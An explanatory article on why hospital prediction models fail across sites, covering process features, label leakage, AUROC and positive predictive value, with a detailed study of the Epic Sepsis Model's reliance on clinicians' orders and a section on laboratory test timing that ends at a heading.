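# Shortcut and process features in medical prediction models that failed across hospitals

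## How hospital prediction models are built, scored and moved

A medical prediction model is a program that estimates from a patient's data how likely the patient is to have a disease or to suffer an event such as death in hospital or readmission within a month. Researchers fit the model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and publish a score for how well it separates patients who had the outcome from those who did not. The score often drops when somebody tries the model at another hospital.

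One reason for the drop is that a model's inputs reflect the hospital as well as the patient. For example, doctors order tests when they suspect an infection, so the order itself predicts infection, even before the result comes back. The main case from everyday practice is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) made by the record-software company Epic. The studies of laboratory timing and of chest X-ray models that identify the hospital are research demonstrations on stored data.

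### The record as a trace of care

A hospital's electronic health record holds its patients' laboratory results, drug orders, vital signs, diagnosis codes, notes and bills. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how this data reaches a model. Staff type entries into the record software, or devices send them in. Engineers copy the databases into a warehouse of simpler tables. Researchers then turn those tables into a grid with one row for each patient (or for each patient at each hour) and one column for each input, or feature. Once a model is in use, an event such as a new laboratory result triggers the same steps on the live record, and the prediction appears as an alert or a flag in the patient's chart.

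These entries serve bedside care, national quality reporting and billing, and nobody makes them to train a model. What gets recorded depends on the patient's condition and the hospital's procedures, whereas researchers running a clinical trial decide beforehand what to measure in every participant. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) gives the example of a patient who may have a raised white blood cell count, a common sign of infection, but no one will know unless a doctor orders the test. Similarly, the date on a diabetes code is when the disease was diagnosed, not when it began, and the billing code for a visit may depend more on reimbursement rules than on why the patient came.

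The amount of data on a patient is itself informative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at Columbia University Medical Center and two affiliated hospitals. They counted the days in the preceding year on which each patient had a laboratory result or a medication order, and measured health by the grade that anaesthesia staff assign to each patient. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, patients whose illness constantly threatened their lives had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. Staff consult the record when they assign the grade, so the two are not wholly independent, but that seems unlikely to account for a fivefold gap. A program that only counted entries would therefore have a rough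 measure of how ill each patient was.

### Training and held-out testing

To train a model, developers pair each past patient's features with a label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict. A fitting procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The label usually comes from the same record as the features, by a rule that might, for example, define "sepsis" as certain codes plus certain results, so it also reflects how the record was kept. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) point out in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that the algorithm cannot distinguish patterns of disease from patterns of hospital routine, and uses every pattern available.

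A flexible model will also fit coincidences. Among a few thousand patients, those born on a Tuesday may happen to have died more often, and a model with access to birth dates can pick that up. To catch this, developers hold back part of the data, a fifth of the patients, say, and score the finished model on that part alone. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, call such a test internal validation, because the held-out patients come from the population that supplied the training data. External validation uses patients from other hospitals. (Van Calster and colleagues also count a test on later patients from the same hospital as external; its more exact name is temporal validation.)

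Training and test data have to be split by patient. Lasko and colleagues note that the developers of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, at first split their data by image, so the same patient could appear in both sets.

### AUROC

The usual performance measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also called the AUC or c-statistic. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

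Suppose a model gives three sick patients the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four well patients the scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each sick patient with each well one gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The sick patient at 0.9 outscores all four well patients, the one at 0.7 outscores three, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. The sick patient therefore has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 9/12 = 0.75. A tie would count as half a pair.

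The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, although every stated risk is now different. Calibration, or whether a stated risk of 30% comes true for 30% of patients, is a separate property, and Van Calster and colleagues rate it at least as important when a model moves to another hospital. The AUROC also depends on which patients are in the test set, since plainly healthy people are easy to rank below the sick. A systematic review, *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, notes that a model predicting delirium (acute confusion) over the next 12 hours can look stronger than one that runs at admission, partly because its inputs are so close in time to the event. The admission-time forecast may still be more useful because it leaves time to act.

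### Positive predictive value

Staff on a ward do not see an AUROC. They see alerts, and what matters to them is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. To produce alerts at all, the hospital must choose a threshold score. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients above the threshold, specificity is the share of well patients below it, and prevalence is the share of all patients who are sick. Then:

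positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Take an invented alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and apply it to 1,000 patients.

| Sick patients per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

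The alert distinguishes sick people from well people equally accurately in every row, but rows with more well people produce more false alerts. Real differences between hospitals are large enough for this to matter. In an ovarian tumour study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. The invented alert would be right 74% of the time at the first rate and 47% at the second. For rare outcomes, a much smaller share of alerts would be correct. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* concerns a cohort in which 0.31% of people had the event, and at that rate about 2 alerts in 100 would be correct.

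A low positive predictive value at a new hospital does not prove that a model has learned the wrong thing, because positive predictive value also depends on prevalence. A fall in AUROC gives more reason to suspect this, because prevalence alone does not affect it.

### Process features, site artifacts, shortcuts and label leakage

A process feature is an input that records what the care system did rather than the patient's physiology. One example is a column that shows whether anyone requested a blood culture overnight. It is set to "yes" hours before the laboratory finds any bacteria.

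A site artifact is a mark in the data that comes from one hospital's equipment, labelling or routines. Suppose one hospital's scanner prints a small arrow in the corner of every film, and a research team pools that hospital's films, mostly of tumours, with mostly normal films from another hospital. The arrow would then predict cancer in the pooled films. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026), a study of public mammography collections, identifies this kind of pooling as the situation in which such marks matter most, and argues that a result on medical images is about anatomy only if the label cannot be obtained from anything else.

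A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the development data but is not a sign of the disease and may not hold elsewhere. For example, if a hospital puts its frailest patients on the fourth floor, a model with access to room numbers will learn that numbers beginning with 4 predict death. That pattern would not hold at a hospital where the fourth floor is the maternity ward.

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs include information that exists only because someone has already suspected or recorded the outcome. For example, a model meant to forecast kidney failure has label leakage if one of its inputs shows whether the patient has a dialysis appointment.

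These categories overlap because they describe different aspects of an input. "Process feature" and "site artifact" describe where it came from, "shortcut" describes how reliable its link with the outcome is, and "label leakage" describes why the information exists. An antibiotic order is always a process feature. It is also label leakage if the model is meant to detect sepsis before doctors do, and it becomes a shortcut if doctors at another hospital using the model prescribe antibiotics more freely.

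Writers also define leakage differently. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, counts as leakage anything that derives from the target or is causally downstream of it, including treatment decisions. Taken literally, with the disease as the target, this definition would include fever caused by an infection. Lasko and colleagues are more careful, treating fever as a real sign but a prediction based on it as of little use if the fever appears when the sepsis is already obvious to staff. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) goes further, arguing that some leakage is appropriate, depending on when and for whom a model makes its predictions.

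Process features can be good predictors. Agniel and colleagues object to treating the effects of care processes as noise, because those effects carry information about the patient. Lasko and colleagues observe that human experts use this information too, as when a radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why, and they see no reason to withhold it from a model.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals, using only demographic and admission details and the list of items billed on the first day. The list might show that a patient had a troponin test (a blood test for heart damage), but not the result. The model reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, against 0.95 for a published model with full records. The comparison is rough, since the full-record model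 came from two other hospitals and had a complete first 24 hours of data. Records of what clinicians did, together with demographic and admission details, were enough to reach most of the full-record model's score, but this does not establish that full-record models rely on clinicians' behaviour.

Whether it is a fault for a model to rely on doctors' suspicions depends on how the model is used. A manager forecasting how many beds will be free on Friday can use those suspicions as an input. A doctor who receives the same prediction as a warning may only be learning what she already suspected. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which she orders a test for a grave condition, the result is normal, and the model still rates the patient as high risk because she ordered the test.

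### From a past score to a future one

When a hospital adopts a model on the strength of a published AUROC, it relies on an argument of roughly this form:

1. The model scored well on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data.
2. The relations it uses also hold at the next hospital, and at the moment when staff would act on the prediction.
3. So it will score well there.

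Held-out testing shows only how well a model predicts outcomes for held-out patients. Those patients had the same doctors and scanners as the patients in the training data, and their labels were assigned by the same rule. A chance link between Tuesday birthdays and the outcome will fail the test because it will not recur in new patients. A link between fourth-floor rooms and the outcome will pass because the hospital put its frail patients there in both sets, and the model will score better for using it.

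When a model is used can matter as much as where. In the example of seven patients with an AUROC of 0.75, the sick patient at 0.9 might have scored that high only because a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. An hour before the order, the same patient would have scored 0.2 and outranked only one well patient. With the same hospital, patients and model, the earlier prediction would reduce the correctly ordered pairs from 9 to 6 and the AUROC to 0.5, which is chance.

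Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, deliberately built models with label leakage. They used 422,534 admissions to one Boston hospital to train three simple models to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone. On held-out patients, the AUROCs ranged from 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that used far more information. The strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The hospital's coders finalise such codes only after discharge, so the models could not be used to predict death for a patient still in hospital. Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 published studies that used this hospital's public data or an earlier edition of it. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs. The review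 covers only these datasets, so the rate elsewhere is unknown.

Testing a model on data from a later period does not necessarily expose leakage. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticise a model of new hypertension that scored very high on unseen data from the following year. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) explains that the model's most influential features reflected decisions made by people who already knew the diagnosis. Even external validation can miss this kind of leakage. Coders at other hospitals also finish their work after discharge, so a second hospital's archive would probably have given Ramadan and colleagues the same inflated figure.

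External validation directly tests how differences between places affect a model, and scores tend to fall. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 on outside data. Adjusting for differences in the patients raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from a more uniform group of patients, who are harder to rank. It is unclear how much of the remaining loss in studies like this comes from hospital routines. Lasko and colleagues suspect that differences built into the way hospitals generate data, such as local routines and case mix, cause many of the failures, but know of no experiment that has compared the share due to these differences with the share due to experimental error.

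Developers need evidence beyond the held-out score to support the claim that the relations will hold. They can test the model at other hospitals, or recompute its score using only what the record held before clinicians first acted on a suspicion. They can also do a feature audit, which checks before the model is used which inputs it relies on and why each one predicts the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues regard a good result at one more hospital as a snapshot of that hospital in that period, and they recommend a local test before any new site starts using a model.

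## The Epic Sepsis Model and clinicians' own orders

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for nearly 1 million hospital stays a year in the United States, and 12.5% to 15% of the patients die in hospital (Habib, Lin and Grant, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, 2021). No validated test settles the diagnosis, and the early signs are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor, says it can be hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024).

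Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Patients who receive them promptly die less often, according to studies cited by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. A US federal quality measure also rewards hospitals for treating early, so staff have a reason to order antibiotics on suspicion alone. But in *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a study of 34,087 patients, about 40% had only possible sepsis, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to those patients' outcomes. An early alert is therefore most useful when a patient really has sepsis and nobody has begun to treat it.

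### How the first version computed a score

Epic counted 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, that used the model in 2021, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic developed the first version on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The data came from three health care organisations that Epic has not named. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory data, medications and procedures as inputs. Kamran and colleagues add that the medication inputs include antibiotics.

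The model outputs a whole number from 0 to 100, which is the estimated probability of sepsis as a percentage. In most of the hospitals studied, the software recalculated it every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

The formula is a penalised logistic regression. The program multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a probability:

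z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is an input, such as a heart rate or a "1" for a drug order, and each b is its weight. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure adds to the model's error score for every large weight, so an input keeps a substantial weight only if it strongly predicts the label.

In an invented example, a patient's vital signs and laboratory results add up to z = −3.5, which gives a probability of 3%. A doctor then orders an antibiotic, which adds 1.2 to the sum, raising it to −2.3 and the probability to 9%. The score has risen from 3 to 9 and crossed a threshold of 6, although the patient's condition has not changed.

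Epic's choice of label made such weights more likely. Karandeep Singh, who worked on both Michigan evaluations of the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Fitting a model to that label favors any feature that tends to come shortly before an intervention, and other orders for the same patient are an obvious candidate. Singh objects that such a model learns to find the cases doctors noticed, at the moment they noticed them, although doctors also miss some cases.

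### From a suspicion to an alert

In a hypothetical case, a patient's temperature rises, and at 2 p.m. a doctor suspects an infection. She orders a lactate measurement (high lactate in the blood can mean that tissues lack oxygen), blood cultures to look for bacteria, and an antibiotic. At 2:15 the record software recalculates the sepsis score, which now includes these orders, and an alert appears. At 2:55 a laboratory result shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

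The doctor already suspected an infection at 2 p.m., and her orders helped set off the alert, which is a case of label leakage. A researcher who later compares the alert with the criteria will still count it as a success, because it came 40 minutes before the criteria were met.

Events usually followed this sequence for real patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Kamran and colleagues identified 3,766 stays in which the patient developed sepsis and checked when staff had placed four kinds of orders.

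| Order | Share of sepsis stays with the order | Median time of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate measurement | 77.6% | 43 minutes before the criteria |
| Antibiotics | 76.4% | 55 minutes before |
| Blood cultures | 72.4% | 46 minutes before |
| Intravenous fluids | 28.5% | 4 minutes after |

In 84.8% of the sepsis stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Lactate was the most common first order, at 47.1%.

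A 2019 study with a co-author from Epic found a similar delay. Bennett and colleagues tested the model at five Colorado hospitals, where the score reached 5 a median of 7 hours after staff first drew blood to measure lactate. Part of the delay came from how the hospitals had set up the software. It did not run in their emergency departments, it updated the score only about every two hours, and it produced the first score a median of 7 hours after admission. The delay alone therefore cannot show that the score rose in response to clinicians' orders.

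### Tests at other hospitals

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues reported what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. Epic's internal documents, and data it had reported with other health systems, gave AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

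At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. The patient had sepsis in 843 of them, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the missed patients still received timely antibiotics (before onset or within three hours after it). The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

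Clinicians treated roughly 1,690 of the sepsis patients on time, and the model flagged 660 of them (39%). They treated about 870 late or not at all, and the model flagged 183 of those (21%). The model was thus about half as likely to flag the patients for whom a warning would have mattered most. Reliance on clinicians' orders would produce this pattern, but so would the fact that some cases of sepsis are easy for both clinicians and the model to detect.

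Epic and Wong and colleagues measured different things, so the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures doesn't by itself show that the model failed at a new hospital. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis by clinical criteria combined with diagnosis codes and counted only scores from before onset. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the disagreement was over the definition and timing of sepsis. Later work on the same hospital supports him. When Kamran and colleagues counted every score up to discharge, the model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.87, above the top of Epic's range. The choice of which scores to count can therefore account for the whole gap, without any difference between Michigan and the hospitals that supplied the development data.

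Bennett and colleagues' result fits the same explanation. In Colorado, the model had an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the early-warning score the hospitals already used. The study identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, which don't record when in the stay it began, so high scores counted in the model's favour even if they came after treatment had started.

Lyons and colleagues (2023) examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that the model may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.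 Different ordering habits could also make a model's performance vary, but differences between patients could explain this pattern without them.

In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the live alert in two county emergency departments in Houston. They included all 145,885 adult visits in 2023, and 5,433 of the patients developed sepsis. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and sepsis began within six hours of the alert in 550 of them, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Sensitivity over the same six hours was 14.7%. Counting sepsis at any time during the visit or the hospital stay that followed raises the positive predictive value to 31.4% and the sensitivity to about 42%.

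Ostermayer and colleagues found that in half of the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after onset, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. Their timing analysis puts 1,126 alerts in the six hours before onset, while their main table puts only 550 there, but the finding that half the alerts came too late does not depend on which count is right. The alert was running throughout the study, so it may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that counted towards the diagnosis.

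### Stopping the clock at the first order

Kamran and colleagues designed their study to separate what the model adds from what clinicians already suspect. They used the scores the software had generated for 77,582 adult stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, 4.9% of which involved patients who developed sepsis. They excluded patients who arrived with sepsis, and those who met the criteria or received treatment before anyone had measured their vital signs.

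The study defined clinical recognition of sepsis as the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate measurement or a blood culture. It used the highest score from each stay up to a cut-off time, because an alert appears the first time a score crosses the threshold. It calculated the AUROC from these maximum scores, then repeated the calculation with earlier cut-offs.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
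|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first of the four orders as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The last two columns use the hospital's own alert threshold of 6. Of the patients flagged before the first order, 5% went on to develop sepsis. That is the same share as among all patients, so the alerts did no better than picking patients at random.

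Kamran and colleagues also calculated the AUROC using only scores from before each kind of order. It hardly changed when the cut-off was the order for fluids, at 0.61, but fell to 0.53 when the cut-off was the blood culture order, the largest drop for any single order. The University of Michigan's press release used this figure, which is why many news reports give 53% and not 47%. The AUROC was 0.55 with the cut-off at the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) and 0.49 at the first diagnostic order (lactate or cultures).

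### What caused the fall

The model appears to work by detecting clinicians' orders. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior author, said in the press release that the team suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The paper only hypothesises that the antibiotic input is responsible.

A competing explanation is that the earlier task is harder for any model. Moving the cut-off earlier removes the orders, but it also removes everything else that happened in the meantime, as patients became more ill and laboratory results accumulated. The median sepsis patient had 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment.

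To measure this, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used no orders. Like Epic's model, it was a penalised logistic regression. Its inputs were vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits. Before the criteria were met, Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.62 and the comparison model had 0.60. Before the first order, Epic's model fell to 0.47 and the comparison model to 0.51.

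A model that did not use orders lost 0.09, and Epic's lost 0.15. By this rough estimate, more than half of the fall would have happened without orders as inputs. The orders might explain the remaining 0.06, but even that is uncertain because the two models differ in other ways. For example, Epic fitted its weights to billed cases from other organisations, and the comparison model used nursing scores, which contain some staff judgement.

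Epic's model was only 0.02 ahead when it had access to the orders. If orders were as informative as the simple reading implies, it should have beaten a model without them by a wider margin. Orders may be less informative than that, or other weaknesses of Epic's model may have offset their advantage. The published figures cannot separate these possibilities.

Kamran and colleagues also sorted the sepsis patients into five groups by how many orders each had at the start of treatment. In all five groups, Epic's model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on those made before patients met the sepsis criteria, so a shortage of data at the start does not explain the whole gap. But this check is not decisive, because within each group the later cut-off still comes with more data and a sicker patient. The gap also shrank as the number of orders grew, as one would expect if a shortage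 of data were part of the problem.

The results for single orders do not clearly implicate antibiotics either. Performance fell further when the evaluation counted only predictions made before diagnostic orders than when it counted only those made before treatment orders. Kamran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model benefits from clinicians' intuition, but they also note that diagnostic orders tended to come first, which alone makes prediction harder.

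An ablation would show more directly how much the model depended on antibiotic orders. Someone with access to the formula could set the antibiotic input to "no order" for every patient, leave the other inputs unchanged, and recalculate the scores at the same cut-offs. If the AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria fell well below 0.62, the model would have depended on that input. Kamran and colleagues instead compared Epic's model with a different model, so their study shows that the alerts gave little warning before clinicians acted, but not how much the antibiotic input contributed. Epic has since revised its model to rely less on antibiotic orders, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

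### The patients without sepsis

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance, and its confidence interval (0.46 to 0.48) excludes 0.5. Taken literally, it means that patients who were about to develop sepsis tended to score a little lower than patients who never did. The way the study compared the two groups probably explains this.

The paper's rule includes a patient's scores up to the earliest of meeting the sepsis criteria, an order that suggests sepsis, and death or discharge. For patients with sepsis, the cutoff was the first order or the time they met the criteria. Patients without sepsis never meet the criteria, and the paper does not clearly state whether an antibiotic order also set the cutoff for them. It reports order times only for patients who developed sepsis. If orders did not count for the others, their scores were included until they died or were discharged.

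That greatly changes the number of scores. The median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours, which is about 258 scores at one every 20 minutes. The median patient with sepsis met the criteria after 5 hours, or about 15 scores, and an order usually came even earlier. Each patient's result is the highest score in the window, and the highest of 258 scores tends to exceed the highest of 15.

If every score were an independent random number, the chance that the sepsis patient had the higher maximum would be 15 ÷ (15 + 258), or about 5%, so a model with no skill would have an AUROC near 0.05. Real scores change slowly from one calculation to the next, so the effect must be far weaker, but it still lowers the AUROC. A model with a little skill could therefore have an AUROC of 0.47.

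Longer stays also inflate the AUROC of 0.87 at the top of the table, which counts scores up to discharge. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 hours for patients without it, so they had about three times as many chances of a high score. If the scores were random and independent, the AUROC would still be 268 ÷ (268 + 86), or about 0.76.

Other researchers have found that this method affects measured performance. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, a study of intensive-care data, reports that longer stays tend to produce higher maximum scores and that results can be skewed when lengths of stay do not match. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on the second version of Epic's model, reports an AUROC of 0.86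 using each patient's maximum score and 0.62 using the individual predictions.

It is safest to read 0.47 as near-chance performance before clinicians acted, rather than as evidence that the model ranked patients the wrong way round. Unequal windows may also account for some of the fall from 0.62, since stopping at the first order shortens the sepsis patients' windows further. The comparison model was evaluated over the same windows, which is another reason to give its results as much weight as the headline figure.

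### Labels made from orders

Moving the cut-off to the first order deals with leakage through the inputs. Orders can also affect the label, because researchers usually have to decide from stored records who had sepsis and when it began.

The most common research definition of sepsis is Sepsis-3, an international consensus from 2016. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* describes how researchers apply it to records. The patient must have a suspected infection, meaning that staff gave antibiotics and ordered a blood culture within the next 24 hours, or ordered a culture and gave antibiotics within the next 72 hours. The patient must also show organ dysfunction, measured as a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which grades how well the main organs are working. Both conditions must occur close together in time.

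Half of this definition records what clinicians did. If nobody notices a patient's sepsis and nobody orders a culture, the patient counts as not having had sepsis, and a model's alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. A model with access to culture and antibiotic orders would have an advantage, because patients without those orders can never meet the definition.

Ostermayer and colleagues used this definition in Houston, so every sepsis case had at least one culture order and one antibiotic order. The Michigan studies used a broader definition. Kamran and colleagues also counted patients as having sepsis if they had two signs of whole-body inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other, even if no one had ordered a culture. Still, 93.9% of their sepsis patients had at least one of the four orders at some point.

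Researchers also date the onset of sepsis differently. In Houston it was the moment the SOFA score rose, while in Epic's development data it was the clinician's intervention. The later the onset is dated, the more orders come before it and the more they help a model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study of another model in one US health care system, found that the model's AUROC, precision and lead time varied substantially with the definition.

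A late onset time is also a poor target for prediction. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that perfectly predicted the Sepsis-3 onset four hours ahead would still have alerted three hours after the average time these clinicians recommended.

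The survey used only eight cases, all of them sepsis, so it does not show how often the same clinicians would have given antibiotics to patients who turned out not to have it. Reading a prepared summary is also easier than noticing a change on a busy ward. But the survey's results agree in direction with the order times from Michigan, where clinicians treating real patients tended to act before the criteria were met, though the median lead was less than an hour.

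### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the study by Wong and colleagues in 2021. In a statement quoted by Jercich, Epic said that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. Epic added that their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", but that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one, with fewer false alerts.

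Kamran and colleagues report that the hospital operations committee at Michigan chose the threshold of 6 for generating alerts, and it is within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would raise the 12% positive predictive value and reduce the 18% of stays with an alert, but it would not change the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

A higher threshold also delays alerts, because a rising score takes longer to reach it. In another validation of Epic's model, reported by EHRIntelligence, thresholds of 8 to 10 were more accurate overall but missed more cases. At those thresholds, clinicians took a first step that showed they suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score was high enough to trigger an alert. The kind of tuning Epic recommended can therefore make alerts more often correct but less useful as warnings.

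Epic also argued that the model is meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that at Michigan it would probably have identified 183 people who might otherwise have been missed. That number comes from the critics' own data, and finding these patients would be a real benefit if they would otherwise have been missed. But the alert burden would have been high, since 6,971 stays had an alert, or 38 for each of the 183 patients. Late antibiotics also do not prove that nobody had suspected sepsis in these patients.

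A further claim, which TechTarget quotes, was that the model had identified patients up to 4 hours before clinicians did. This was the best case, and the median lead time of 0 minutes in Houston and the results before the first order at Michigan don't suggest that such warnings were typical. MedCity News (2021) reports that Epic also pointed to the Colorado study, where its model had beaten the hospitals' existing score. But that study also reported the 7-hour delay after the first lactate sample. Epic responded to the charge of secrecy by saying that customers could see the full formula and its inputs, which matters for whether a feature audit was possible.

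In 2024, after the study by Kamran and colleagues, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows. According to the spokesperson, they had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and patients had received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner without an increase in antibiotic use.

This reply is harder to dismiss because it concerns patients' outcomes, which an AUROC does not measure. An alert that tells a doctor nothing new may still help if it leads her to act faster on what she suspects, or if it brings in a nurse or pharmacist who did not know. *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, an AJMC article by members of a team that introduced Epic's system, makes a similar case, arguing that validation studies show how a model performs "in a vacuum". But it also calls process and people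 the cornerstones of improvement, which makes it difficult to credit the model with the result. Hospitals usually train staff and rewrite procedures when they introduce an alert, and a reminder based on any simple rule might have worked as well.

The studies of the alert in use do not all agree either. Kamran and colleagues cite an emergency department study by Burgin and colleagues, which found that patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used Epic's model.

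## Laboratory test timing as a predictor of survival

A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection. An order for a blood count is a weaker clue, because doctors order blood counts for many reasons. Still, knowing that one was ordered, and when, helps predict what will happen to the patient, even without the result.

The existence of a test is informative because people who are well and see no doctor have no results on file. The hour of the test is informative because most clinics close in the evening, so a sample taken after midnight usually comes from a patient in a hospital bed or an emergency department. Weekend timing is informative for a similar reason. The time since the last test of the same kind can be especially informative, since a repeat after six hours suggests that a clinician is worried and a repeat after a year suggests a check-up. These are all process features,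 and the studies that measure their value all used stored records.

### Two hospitals and 272 tests

Agniel and colleagues made the largest comparison of test timing with test results. They used the records of 669,452 patients who had at least one encounter at Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston between July 2005 and July 2006. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records showed the patient as alive three years after that period ended. The hospitals learned of deaths mainly by matching patients to a federal death register. The data did not include dates of death, so the study could not model how long patients lived.

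The researchers included every laboratory test with a numeric result that at least 1,000 patients had received during the year, except HIV tests, which they excluded for privacy. That left 272 tests. For each patient and each test, they randomly picked one occasion from the year and looked up the previous one, as far back as 2001.

Their first experiment used only the fact that a patient had received the test, along with age, sex and race. The second compared two models for each test, which in outline were:

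value model: log-odds of survival = age, sex and race + f(result) + high or low flag

timing model: log-odds of survival = age, sex and race + g(hour) + day of the week

Here f and g are flexible curves fitted to the data. A straight line would fit white blood cell counts poorly because survival is lower at both very low and very high counts. For patients with two tests of the same kind, both models also included the earlier test's variables, and the timing model included the hours between the tests. Another model combined results and timing.

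### White blood cell counts

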